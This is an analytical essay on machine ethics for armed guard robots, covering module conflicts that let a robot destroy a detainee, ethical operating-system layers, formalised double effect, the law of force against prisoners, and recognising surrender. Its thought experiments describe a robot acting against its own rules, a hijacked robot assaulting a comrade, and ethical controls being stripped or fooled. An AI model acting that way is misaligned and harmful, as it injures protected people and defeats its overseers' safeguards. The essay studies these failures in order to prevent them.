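Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. An inspector who examines only one module will miss this, because the self-defence module contains only the duty to disable some attackers and the detainee module contains only the ban on disabling detainees. The conflict also depends on custody, because Robert has to keep the prisoner close and closeness triggers the defensive rule.

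The contradiction does not determine what Robert does, so some part of the control software has to decide which command reaches the motors. If defensive commands take priority, a sensible setting for a rescue robot under attack, Robert destroys the sparkbot even though its detainee module still correctly lists the act as forbidden.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, give a general account of this kind of failure. They attach four things to every module: a list of states it treats as obligatory, a list it treats as optional, a list it treats as forbidden, and a knowledge base of what it knows and can do. They then compare two ways of looking for a contradiction:

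- A local check combines the robot's knowledge of the world with one module.
- A global check combines the robot's knowledge, the robot's own obligations and prohibitions, and all the modules together.

In the example, a care robot has a poor patient. Its empathy module requires it to take care of the patient's needs. Its information module contains the facts that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any. According to the robot's general knowledge, taking care of someone who needs money means giving him money, the robot must have money to give it, and it can get money only by selling drugs or through some legal activity. The robot therefore has to sell drugs, which is illegal, even though its designers have forbidden illegal acts.

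Both modules pass the local check. The empathy module's check lacks the information about the patient's finances, and neither check includes the robot's overall ban on illegal acts. The global check finds the contradiction, and an ordinary theorem prover, SNARK, produced the proof. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their laboratory's earlier method for hospital robots checked modules only locally.

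### A layer that every action must pass through

The proposed remedy is an ethical substrate, a layer of the operating system between all of the robot's higher-level software and its sensors and motors. This layer checks every plan and action, including those from modules whose makers never considered ethics. Ideally, it also certifies every change to the system, such as adding, updating or deleting a module.

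Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put this ethical layer low in the system partly because of theft. If a military robot's ethical controls run as an application on top of the operating system, a terrorist group that steals the robot can delete them and keep the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that a substrate would make this trivial re-engineering impossible. That seems too strong, since a thief with enough skill could replace the operating system as well. Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) adds to the doubt by reporting that turning an ethical robot into an unethical one proved easier than its author had realised.

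In Robert's case, the substrate would run a global check for contradictions when the handlers tried to install the detainee module. If it found one, it could reject the module or try to repair the conflict. To repair it, the substrate would isolate a minimal set of premises that produces the contradiction. It would then look for a consistent set that differs as little as possible from the original, with the difference measured, for example, by the number of additions and deletions. Finally, it would pass the corrections back to the modules.

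Both responses could be bad for a prisoner. Rejecting the newest module would leave Robert with its self-defence rule and no rules about detainees, which is dangerous if its handlers send it out to take prisoners anyway. Counting changes does not identify the safer repair, because in the simplified example, deleting the ban on disabling detainees and deleting the rule requiring Robert to disable attackers each restore consistency with one change. People would have to mark the duty not to harm prisoners as a premise that no repair may change.

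The global check uses only the information the robot has when the check runs, so it can miss conflicts that arise later. If the handlers install the detainee module before any sparkbot has attacked Robert, line 1 of the derivation is missing and the check finds no contradiction. The conflict appears only months later, when Robert captures a sparkbot that has since knocked it over. Either certification at installation has to cover situations the robot may meet later, or the substrate has to catch the conflict when Robert proposes the action.

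The method also needs an accurate logical description of each module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to work by any means, including a neural network or "throwing darts at a wall", provided it comes with the four items of information or someone can construct them automatically. They rely on formal results showing that logic can represent any computation. Those results guarantee that a description exists but do not give engineers a practical way to extract one from a large neural network. If the description omits a behaviour, the check will miss it.

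Researchers had not built the substrate in full when its authors proposed it. The laboratory's system at the time was an "ethical stack" of four layers that the robot software DIARC could call on:

- a fast, shallow screen that decides whether a situation needs ethical reasoning;
- reasoning by analogy with earlier decisions;
- DCEC, which is slower and more powerful;
- a version of DCEC with richer conditionals, for statements such as "if the robot had been more empathetic, the officer would have thrived".

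In Sequence 2, Robert's restraint is attributed to this multi-layered framework, connected at the level of the operating system. A year later, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that the approach fails their own requirement, because DIARC uses the framework only when it classifies a situation as ethically charged. They considered the approach satisfactory for military use in the near term, until they are given engineering control of the operating system. This limitation matters for prisoners because, if the system doesn't classify a situation as ethically charged, a defensive reflex would bypass the layers that could stop it. The laboratory's publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes a 2018 chapter called "Ethical Operating Systems", so the group continued to work on the idea.

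Later research complicates the goal of a contradiction-free robot. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that must solve an ethical problem using reports from many other agents, and call inconsistency in such a setting "a virtual guarantee". A camp where several robots and sensors report on the same prisoners would be such a setting. A substrate that rejected every contradictory input would reject many of these reports, so it would need a way to decide which to accept.

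A veto can also make a robot's decisions worse. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) examines agents that keep a conclusion even though their own assessment counts against it. In its central example, the process that keeps the conclusions is better informed than the process that assesses them, so forcing the agent to defer to the assessment would make it worse at handling its conclusions. The paper also answers the objection that nobody should trust an agent built to disregard its own judgement. It argues that the agent in the example disregards its judgement only selectively, and that a defender of the veto has to explain why removing this selectivity makes the agent more competent.

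The argument is about beliefs and does not transfer directly to force, but it identifies a risk. Suppose the module that controls a restraint has pressure readings showing that a prisoner's hand is losing circulation, while the substrate has only a rule against loosening restraints. The substrate would wrongly stop the module from loosening the restraint. Vetoing an attack on a disarmed prisoner rarely does comparable harm. This is another reason to give the substrate a firm veto over force and a much weaker one over care.

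### Akrasia or an ordinary software conflict

Bringsjord and colleagues chose revenge because it is a real temptation for soldiers, which most have resisted but some have not. They also wanted a case in which revenge could not coincide with a lawful act, as it can when a soldier has clearance to kill an enemy he hates, so they gave Robert an order that it could break only by taking revenge. They hypothesise that behaviour which looks akratic from the outside could be an unintended consequence of "improper engineering", and do not claim that anyone would build a vengeful robot.

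The label draws attention to a problem an inspector could miss. Robert has the correct rule and can prove what it requires. If an officer asked Robert whether it may destroy a detainee, Robert would answer correctly, and the officer might approve it for guard duty. Inspectors therefore have to examine what the whole robot does as well as what it can derive about its duties.

The demonstration is weak evidence that robots will develop such desires, because the story assumes the desire for revenge. Being knocked over does not make a machine want anything unless someone has written software that turns damage into a goal. The simplified derivation above contains no desire, but it still produces a robot that may destroy its prisoner, a result engineers would ordinarily call a conflict between two specifications.

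The logic also supports this reading. Under DCEC's rule connecting obligation to conduct, a robot that recognises its duty intends to carry it out, but the definition of akrasia requires that the robot not intend to. If the rule's premises hold when Robert acts, Robert's combined knowledge base contradicts itself, and any statement can be proved from it, as in Chisholm's paradox. Seven of the eight conditions are then provable whatever Robert has done. Only the test that removes the desire can still fail, because it requires that something not be provable. To keep the definition informative, an engineer would have to ensure that one of the rule's premises fails, or use a logic that tolerates contradictions.

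A ranking of goals can describe the same behaviour without any inner conflict. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) sorts an agent's values into priority levels and places its desires among them according to a number, μ, called its degree of morality. A lower μ gives the desires higher priority. Suppose Robert's top value is not harming detainees and its second is saving battery power. With μ = 1, revenge comes before both values and Robert destroys the sparkbot. With μ = 2, revenge comes between them, so Robert spares the sparkbot but might still waste power chasing others. With μ = 3, revenge comes last. A robot with μ = 1 follows its ranking exactly, so whoever chose the number is at fault. The ranking is easier to inspect than a desire that "overrides" a belief in some unspecified way.

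Calling the case a conflict between modules may not settle whether it is akrasia, however. Haas (2014) draws on computational modelling and neuroscience to argue, in *Weakness of Will*, that people act against their better judgement because known subsystems interact suboptimally. If she is right, badly coordinated modules are a reasonable model of human akrasia too, although Robert would still not experience temptation. The label matters less to an engineer than the cause, because a global check looks for the same contradiction either way.

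Some members of the group later studied a robot that harms someone without any desire to do so. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) describes a simulation in which a virus takes over a robot's action system whenever the robot finds a wounded comrade and forms the intention to help. The virus makes the robot assault him instead. A robot without a model of its own agency observes the assault and infers that it intended both to help and to harm, which is absurd. When the researchers add rules for self-monitoring and self-control, the robot stops the hijacking, though someone else would still have to treat the comrade's wound. Because the harmful act does not come from the robot's own desire, this is not akrasia, and a guard robot would need protection against both akrasia and hijacking.

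The example is also limited because the prisoner is a sparkbot, which is a machine, and the Geneva Conventions protect people. Robert's duty to spare it comes from an order. If the order had been to destroy all captured sparkbots, destroying one would not have been akratic, because Robert would have had no contrary belief to violate. Likewise, a robot that executes human prisoners would not be akratic if an unlawful rule in its software led it to believe that it may do so. The definition compares a robot's conduct with its own beliefs about its duties, so people still have to make sure that those beliefs match the law.

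The story also covers only a duty to refrain, but the eight conditions could apply to neglect. Suppose a guard robot believes it ought to bring a prisoner water by noon and also has a strong goal of keeping its battery full. At half past eleven it stays on the charger, knowing it will miss the deadline, and at one o'clock it still believes it should have gone. If the goal counts as a desire, the robot has acted akratically. A consistency check at installation could easily miss this conflict, because charging and fetching water clash only when the battery is low just before a deadline.

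## Force against a prisoner: attack, escape and self-defence

Robert's prisoner had done nothing to provoke it since its capture. Human prisoners sometimes attack or try to escape, and the law then allows their guards to use some force. Suppose an armed robot guards forty prisoners at the collection point. On the same afternoon, one prisoner strikes the robot with a tent pole, a second attacks another prisoner, and a third runs for the road.

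The ICRC's updated commentary on Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention, which Japan's Ministry of Defense has published in translation, explains when a human guard may use weapons against prisoners. Article 42 applies from the moment of capture, so it covers collection points as well as camps, and it applies to every kind of weapon. Guards may use weapons as a last resort to stop an escape, to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat to life or body, or to control a violent riot, but never as a punishment.

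### A prisoner strikes the robot

If the prisoner had swung the pole at a human guard, the guard could have grabbed it or pushed him away. The guard could have shot him only if the blows threatened someone's life or body and nothing milder would stop them. A robot has no life to defend, which suggests the following argument:

1. Leaving aside escapes and riots, a guard may seriously injure a prisoner only to avert an imminent threat to somebody's life or body.
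2. Damage to a robot does not in itself threaten anybody's life or body.
3. Damage to a robot therefore cannot by itself justify seriously injuring a prisoner.

The argument also covers remote-controlled robots, because the operator is elsewhere. Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*. They define robot self-defence as force that protects a person in the robot's care from immediate physical danger when safe retreat is impossible. They exclude force that a robot uses to defend only itself, because its owners can repair or replace it.

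One reply is that losing the robot may endanger other people, for instance if it is the only thing keeping a hostile crowd away from the prisoners. This is a good reply when it is true, but the force is then justified as defence of those people rather than of the robot. Somebody must be able to identify who is in danger and why the danger is imminent. Force used to protect a robot that is due to fetch water tomorrow does not meet this test, especially if there is a spare.

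The prisoner may also be hitting the robot to reach someone it is shielding, which makes it an attack on that person. Or the prisoner may be trying to take the robot's gun. That would be a real threat, but it is mostly a reason to fit a gun that nobody can fire by hand, or to fit no gun at all.

If none of these complications applies, the robot may back away, call a guard or take hold of the pole, and the camp may discipline the prisoner afterwards. Designers should expect such attacks. Cooney and colleagues collect reports of a man in Moscow beating a robot with a baseball bat and of a group of children kicking one, copying each other as the attack escalated.

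### A prisoner attacks another prisoner

When a prisoner attacks another prisoner, the permission to use force still largely applies, because a human is in danger. Standing by would also breach the captor's duty to protect prisoners under Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention. But "last resort" should be stricter for a robot than for a human guard. A guard who wrestles an armed prisoner may die, so shooting can be the only reasonable option. A robot can block the attack with its body, so its users have to try that before shooting counts as a last resort.

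Cooney and colleagues wanted to know what researchers and the public thought of robots that defend people. For their literature review, they took the first 50 results from each of three databases, added 60 papers by hand, and removed duplicates and irrelevant work. None of the remaining 107 publications directly addressed self-defence as a secondary job for a social robot.

The survey showed eight short animations to 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States. In each, an attacker assaulted a victim and a defender stepped in. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car, and the force ranged from pushing or disarming to firearms. Participants rated the acceptability of the defender's actions from 1 to 7.

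- Participants were least accepting of the car as a defender and of a robot using lethal force.
- They were most accepting of a robot that pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force.
- Only one average fell below neutral, which was the rating for the car in Japan.
- Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, but American participants showed no significant preference.
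- Americans were more accepting of lethal force by a robot, and Japanese participants of pushing and disarming.

The results fit the idea that a robot should hold an attacker rather than shoot him, but they are weak evidence for anything more precise. No animation showed a *human* defender using lethal force, so participants may have objected to the shooting and not to the robot. The researchers also discarded 58 of the 307 American responses as invalid but only 5 of the Japanese ones, which makes the comparison between countries less reliable. Neither the victims nor the attackers were prisoners, whom the robot's owners have a duty to protect.

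### Double effect as a test a computer can run

Force that protects one prisoner may injure another, and the principle of double effect is an old attempt to determine when that is acceptable. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises the principle in DCEC as a set of conditions on an action α by agent a at time t. Γ is the robot's background information, σ is the situation, and H is the last moment the robot considers. A function μ gives each effect a positive or negative value at each moment.

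**F1. The action is not forbidden.**

Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

The robot may act only if it cannot prove that it ought to refrain. The published formula has an extra "not" before the O, which would allow an action when the robot could *not* prove it permissible. This looks like a mistake, since the accompanying text requires only that the action is not forbidden. Even the corrected version is more permissive than the group's 2006 method, which required a proof of permissibility, because F1 would allow a forbidden action if the engineers forgot to include the rule prohibiting it.

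**F2. The good outweighs the bad by more than a threshold γ.**

Σ (value of effects the action starts − value of effects it ends) > γ

The sum covers every moment from t + 1 to H. A death keeps counting until H, so a longer horizon gives it more weight relative to a short-lived harm.

**F3. The agent intends a good effect and no bad one.**

- F3a: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(good, y)) for at least one good effect, which must be enough to satisfy F2 without the other good effects.
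- F3b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(bad, y)) for every bad effect.

I is the intention operator, and y is a later moment within the horizon. Matching formulas cover ending a bad state or a good one.

**F4. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.**

Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(bad, t₁), Holds(good, t₂))

The symbol ▷ means "is a means to". To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the software deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. The bad effect was a means if the good effect then fails to occur, and otherwise only a side effect.

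**F5. The agent would rather not have to act.** This clause requires the action to be unavoidable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not formalise it because it involves difficult reasoning about how things could have been different.

They tested the conditions on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. Each death had a value of −1 and γ was 0.5. Switching the trolley to a track with one person on it met the conditions. Pushing a person in front of the trolley failed F4, because without that person nothing would stop the trolley.

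Checking F3 requires access to the robot's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. The action passes F3 if the car only wants to avoid the person, but fails if the car has learned to like killing dogs. Similarly, holding a violent prisoner would fail if the robot also intended to hurt him in revenge. But nobody can check the intentions of a closed system that only turns camera images into movements. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes rules by Berreby and colleagues that don't require access to intentions. They consider only the action, its effects and whether a bad effect leads to a good one, so they would not detect that the robot was also acting out of revenge.

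### Holding or shooting the attacker

The 2017 system cannot handle uncertainty, though *Strength Factors* (2017) proposed an uncertainty system for this kind of logic. A guard robot mostly has to work with probabilities. The figures below, for one prisoner beating another with a tent pole, are invented, as are the weights of 1 for death and 0.3 for a serious but non-fatal injury.

| Robot's action | Victim dies | Victim seriously injured | Attacker dies | Attacker seriously injured | Expected harm |
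|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands by | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Holds the attacker | 4% | 15% | 1% | 10% | 0.125 |
| Shoots the attacker | 2% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.67 |

The expected harm of holding him, for example, is 0.04 + 0.01 for the deaths plus 0.3 × (0.15 + 0.10) for the injuries. Holding him is clearly the best option, and shooting him is worse than doing nothing, even without counting the risk from stray bullets.

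If each harm counts once, F2 can compare each action with standing by. Holding gains 0.225 and shooting loses 0.32, so shooting fails. Holding passes if γ is 0.1 but fails if γ is 0.5, the value used in the trolley simulations, where the deaths were certain.

Now suppose the attacker has an axe and will kill two prisoners on average if nobody stops him. Shooting him would reduce expected deaths to 0.6, including his own, and holding him would reduce them to 0.3. The gains of 1.4 and 1.7 both exceed 0.5, so F2 permits either action. The law of defending others does not permit shooting him, because shooting is not a last resort if holding him would work. F5 might rule out the shooting, but the software does not include F5.

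The doctrine can also be stricter than the law. Suppose the robot has a gun but no mechanical arms, and one prisoner is about to kill another. Shooting reduces the victim's chance of death from 90% to 5%, but gives the attacker a 90% chance of dying. The gain is 0.85 − 0.90, or −0.05, so F2 forbids the shot. The law generally lets a guard save an innocent person by killing the attacker, whether or not more people survive as a result. An engineer could give the attacker's life a lower value, but that would put the moral decision into μ.

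F4 hardly constrains the robot in any of these cases. If the software deletes the attacker, the attack disappears too and the victim is unharmed, so the attacker's injury counts as a side effect, even when the robot stops the attack *by* injuring him. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, describe a simulation in which an AI that controls access to guns lets police kill a gunman to save four officers. They write that double effect permits saving bystanders "by killing the criminal", which sounds like using harm as a means. The deletion test would explain why the software accepts it. The doctrine of triple effect would justify the same verdict more openly, because it allows harm as a means provided the agent does not intend it. The proof took about three seconds on a laptop, which is a long delay when someone is being beaten.

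### A prisoner runs

Digging a tunnel or hoarding food is only preparation, and guards may not use weapons to stop it. An attempt carries only disciplinary punishment, even for a repeated offence, as the ICRC's casebook explains. For a prisoner of war who is actually running, the wartime rule can be written as a procedure:

1. Is he still in the captor's power? If not, Article 42 no longer applies, and a person must decide whether he is a lawful target again.
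2. Can anything short of a weapon stop him? If so, use it.
3. Has he had a warning he can understand, and time to obey? If not, warn him.
4. Has he stopped? If so, secure him and use no further force.
5. Is a weapon the only remaining way to stop him, and is the case extreme enough? If so, the guard *may* use one, with no more force than necessary.

In a peacetime prison, the Nelson Mandela Rules and the Basic Principles give a different procedure:

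1. Is he trying to escape? If so, staff may use the minimum physical force that is strictly necessary.
2. Does he present a grave danger to life? If not, do not use a firearm.
3. Will less extreme means fail? If not, use those means.
4. Is intentional lethal fire strictly unavoidable to protect life? If not, do not shoot to kill.

Suppose the same unarmed man flees in both settings. He ignores two warnings in his own language and is faster than the robot, and no troops are close enough to catch him. The peacetime procedure rules out a firearm at the question about danger to life, because he threatens nobody.

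The wartime procedure reaches its last question, and the answer depends on what "extreme" means. The ICRC's 1960 commentary allowed guards to fire when nothing else would stop the attempt at once, which fits this case. The updated commentary acknowledges that captors want to keep prisoners from rejoining the fight, but holds that Article 42 matches human rights standards of necessity and proportionality in many respects. On that view, shooting the prisoner is probably unlawful. The updated commentary also states that lethal force is never justified without a threat to life or body, but it says this when discussing situations other than escape, so the point is not quite settled.

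A robot that does not shoot unarmed prisoners as they flee complies with either reading, so its designer does not have to choose between them. Some prisoners will get away and fight again. A commander may find that hard to accept, but could send a drone to follow an escaped prisoner and troops to recapture him.

It is harder for a robot to judge whether an escaping prisoner is still in the captor's power. Some experts think an escape succeeds only when the prisoner reaches friendly forces or leaves enemy-controlled territory. Others think he can become a target as soon as he is outside the camp or no longer under direct pursuit. A collection point may have no fence, and a slow robot may soon stop pursuing him. Under the second view, he could then lose his protection because the robot was slow. Its software should keep treating him as a prisoner until a person decides otherwise.

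A robot could give warnings better than a human guard, since it can store them in many languages. The warning still has to reach the prisoner, who may be deaf or unable to hear it over shellfire. According to the commentary, a captor who lays unmarked mines outside a camp without telling the prisoners may in effect be using weapons against them without warning. An autonomous robot that fired at anyone who crossed an invisible line would work much like such a mine.

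### Three methods, three events

Designers could settle these conflicts by applying the doctrine of double effect, weighing expected harm, or ranking the rules in a strict order, so that a lower rule never overrides a higher one. One such order, from highest to lowest, would be to avoid seriously injuring anyone, protect prisoners from each other, prevent escapes, and preserve the robot.

| Method | Prisoner strikes the robot | Prisoner attacks another | Unarmed prisoner runs |
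|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority order | Back away | Hold him if the top rule tolerates a small risk of injury, otherwise stand by | Follow him, but do not shoot |
| Double effect | Depends on the value of the robot | Hold him, but shooting may also pass if several lives are at stake | Depends on the prohibitions and on the value of stopping him |
| Weighing expected harm | Depends on the value of the robot | Hold him | Depends on what he may do later |

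The strict order is safest when a prisoner hits the robot or runs away, but it may leave the victim of an assault unprotected. In the example, holding the attacker has an 11% chance of killing or seriously injuring him, so a rule that tolerates no such risk forbids it. The do-no-harm principle in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) has a similar weakness. It permits a plan only if the plan causes none of the bad facts in the final state, so it allows a robot to watch the beating because the robot did not cause the injuries.

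Weighing harm works well for the assault but badly for the escaping prisoner. If someone estimates a 30% chance that he will return to his unit and kill three people, letting him go has an expected harm of 0.9 deaths. A shot with a 50% chance of killing him then looks justified, although he is unarmed and the three deaths are speculation. Double effect has the same problem unless F1 prohibits shooting him. Both methods could also allow seriously injuring a prisoner to protect a robot if it is expensive enough.

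Combining these approaches seems better than using any one of them alone. Fixed prohibitions would first rule out shooting unarmed people who are running away and seriously injuring people to protect equipment. The robot would then choose the remaining action with the least expected harm. A check on intentions would still be useful against a module like Robert's.

### Less-lethal force and its misuse

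Instead of a gun, a robot could carry a stun weapon, a net, sticky foam, tear gas or a dazzling light. Cooney and colleagues mention AnBot, a Chinese security robot that carried a stun gun and was being tested at an airport, and a drone that temporarily incapacitated a volunteer with a taser in a 2014 demonstration.

"Less-lethal" has no internationally agreed definition. According to the ICRC commentary, which cites 2020 United Nations guidance on these weapons in law enforcement, the term often refers to weapons designed to carry a lower risk of death or serious injury than firearms when officers use them within strict limits. They can still kill, and the commentary gives the examples of rubber bullets fired at the head or chest from close range, riot-control agents used in enclosed spaces, and repeated electric shocks. Article 42, including its requirement for a warning, therefore also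 applies to a robot's stun gun. Aiming a firearm at the legs does not make it less-lethal, and the commentary treats such a shot as potentially deadly force.

United Nations standards also favour giving officers protective equipment and alternatives to firearms. A robot keeps human guards out of reach, which removes one common reason for using a weapon. When circumstances require lethal force, the law does not oblige guards to try something milder first, but rules of engagement can add that obligation. They should do so for robots, which can tolerate the delay better than a guard under attack.

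The main worry about a stun weapon on a robot is that it would be too easy to use. An operator in another building runs no risk and may never hear the prisoner. The operator could shock a prisoner for refusing to work, which is punishment and therefore unlawful. Prisoners could stage a fight so that the robot hurts a rival or leaves its post, and an outsider could feed it false sensor data. Its software may also classify play-fighting as an assault. Wrongly holding someone for a few seconds usually does little harm, but a mistaken shock can kill.

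Some safeguards are simple to program. The robot could be set not to fire at a man who is lying still, to limit the number of shocks it gives, and to keep a record that nobody at the camp can delete. Article 121 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the captor to hold an official inquiry whenever a sentry kills or seriously injures a prisoner, or may have done so. The commentary does not discuss robot sentries, but an inquiry into a death caused by one would need that record.

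## Recognising surrender and protected status

The rules on force against a prisoner take for granted that the robot has already identified him as one. A robot has only images, heat readings, sounds and messages to go on, and it has to turn them into a statement such as "this man is surrendering" before any rule about surrender applies. In the notation for defeasible rules, the simplest duty is:

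- s1: surrendering(p) ⇒O ¬attack(p)

If smoke hides a man's raised hands, surrendering(p) never enters the robot's knowledge base and s1 has no effect. The robot can then shoot a protected man without violating its own rules. A more cautious rule would permit an attack only when the robot has positive evidence that the person is not protected, so the robot would have to wait when evidence is missing.

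Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, pointed out that work on ethical reasoning for robots had taken the answer to "is that soldier surrendering?" as given. He describes a robot whose only rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that its operator does not own. When the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, the robot drives into it. An improved version relies on its own sensors, but knocks the tower down when the operator claims that the owner has given it to him. Although the rule is correct in both cases, the robot acts on false information. An operator could deceive an armed robot in the same way by claiming that a man with his hands up is holding a grenade.

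### What the sensors would have to establish

The conditions for being hors de combat combine as follows:

horsDeCombat(p) = (inPower(p) ∨ surrendering(p) ∨ incapacitated(p)) ∧ ¬hostileAct(p) ∧ ¬escaping(p)

The symbol ∨ means "or". Each term needs evidence from a sensor or a record, and each leaves something for judgement.

| Condition | What a robot can record | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|
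| In the enemy's power | His position, guards nearby, an entry in a capture log | Whether anyone really controls him |
| Clearly expresses an intention to surrender | Raised hands, a dropped rifle, a white cloth, spoken words | What he means by them |
| Incapacitated by wounds or sickness | Stillness, posture, blood, body heat | Whether he is unconscious, asleep, hiding or taking aim |
| No hostile act | Shots, a thrown grenade, a radio call | Whether the call directs artillery or asks for a medic |
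| No attempt to escape | Speed and direction | Whether he is running from his captors or from a shell |

Of the three grounds for protection, incapacity is the closest to something a robot can physically measure, because it depends on the state of the person's body. Surrender depends on the person's intention, and custody depends on the situation around them. Protection from attack also requires that the person commit no hostile act and not try to escape. A single photograph cannot establish either condition, so the robot must keep watching.

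The ICRC's October 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains why surrender is especially difficult to recognise. States have never agreed on a single way to express it. France and Belgium are among those that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to negotiate. A soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon. A wounded man may lie still, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical care. His status can change within seconds, so a robot that classified him as a target on its approach would have to check again immediately before firing.

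A civilian's protection can also depend on intention. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he does it for personal gain, but loses it if he does it to help the other side, because he is then taking a direct part in hostilities. A camera could record exactly the same theft in both cases, and higher resolution would not show why he did it.

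### Surrenders to robots in Ukraine

Soldiers have surrendered to robots, but in most published accounts people recognised the surrender. The Kyiv Independent's *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops* (9 July 2025) reported a claim by Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade that it had, for the first time in history, captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. According to the brigade's account in Espreso's *3rd Assault Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots*, flying drones and explosive ground robots attacked fortifications in the Kharkiv region. When another robot approached a destroyed dugout, the survivors announced their surrender, and drones guided them to Ukrainian forces.

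Later accounts differ. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported seventeen prisoners and described a robot that broadcast a demand to surrender or die. *'Robots don't bleed'*, an April 2026 CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, describes two prisoners and quotes the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, as claiming that nobody fired a shot. If the accounts concern the same operation, his claim is hard to reconcile with the brigade's description of the attack. CNN considered the claim of a historic first hard to corroborate.

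The reports are clearer about who controlled the machines. Kottasová and colleagues describe a pilot operating them from miles away from the front line, and Zinkevych told them that a human must always make the final decision. The phrase "without infantry" also needs qualifying, because The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Ukrainian soldiers were waiting to take the men prisoner. The Independent's *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian assault using only unmanned robots, says Zelensky* (2026) quotes an April 2026 speech in which President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that unmanned machines had taken an enemy position and its occupiers had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* notes that it is unclear which mission he meant.

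In a second case, from late January 2026, the Ukrainian company DevDroid released footage of three Russian soldiers surrendering to its TW-7.62, an armed ground robot. They walk with their arms raised and then lie down, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays a Business Insider interview. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Force Four Russian Soldiers to Surrender* gives DevDroid's account that the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade guided them by remote control. Oleg Fedorishin, the company's director of research and development, said that military units do not give manufacturers full details. He thought Ukrainian soldiers were probably nearby and said that flying drones supported the mission.

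The largest claim comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in eastern Ukraine. *Ukraine outfoxes Russia near Donetsk's fortress belt* (Mukhina, 2026) reported 250 Russian prisoners on 28 September. A few days later, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) attributed a figure of more than 250 to Kyiv and described robots dropped behind Russian lines and armoured vehicles loaded with explosives. The Third Army Corps, which ran the operation, published a video of dozens of prisoners, but *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) warns that nobody can verify the footage independently. Some of the prisoners say in the video that they had run out of supplies and eaten bark and grass, so hunger may have mattered as much as the robots did.

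In *Operation Vivaldi*, published in The Straits Times on 18 November, Reuters describes the ground vehicles as remotely controlled and reports that assault troops advanced alongside them. The 250 are therefore not a count of surrenders to machines. Reuters could not verify Ukraine's battlefield accounts. Vanguardia's *Ucrania despliega vehículos kamikaze ‘zombies’ para volar las defensas rusas* (2026) calls the explosive vehicles autonomous, but this may mean only that nobody was on board.

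Operators also have difficulty seeing a surrender. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) explains that the operator of a ground robot watches through a camera mounted low on the vehicle, while a reconnaissance drone shows the scene from above. The article concerns an attack near Lyman in late October, in which Russian sources counted 28 ground robots. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed it by 6 November. If an attack involves that many robots, someone has to watch every robot's camera feed for raised hands.

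Robots are also becoming more autonomous in other functions. In November 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard regiment announced that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres along a planned route without an operator's intervention (UA.News, *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, 2026). Self-driving alone does not make a robot an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but such a robot could meet a surrendering soldier while its radio link is down and nobody is watching its camera.

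Ukraine has made surrender easier to recognise by telling Russian soldiers how to do it. Through its "I Want to Live" programme, it asks them to make contact in advance, drop their weapons, keep their hands visible and follow a set route, according to IBTimes UK's *Putin's Battlefield Blunder* (2026). The operator then expects a particular person at a particular place and has less to infer from a gesture. A robot could probably check these steps more easily than it could interpret an unexpected wave. But a captor cannot make such a procedure a condition of protection, so a soldier who has never heard of the programme is still protected if he clearly surrenders in some other way.

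Anyone who sends a robot to broadcast "surrender or die" is offering safety to people who give up, and so must be able to notice when someone accepts. If the robot is autonomous and has no means of recognising surrender, its users cannot honour that offer.

### Weapons that stay active for hours

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) asks whether it would be ethical to use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. He starts from the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to spare people who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. He thinks the inability to recognise surrender does not rule out using these weapons if the target has only a limited opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. Highly autonomous weapons, or those with a long time between release and impact, are likely to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender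 reliably.

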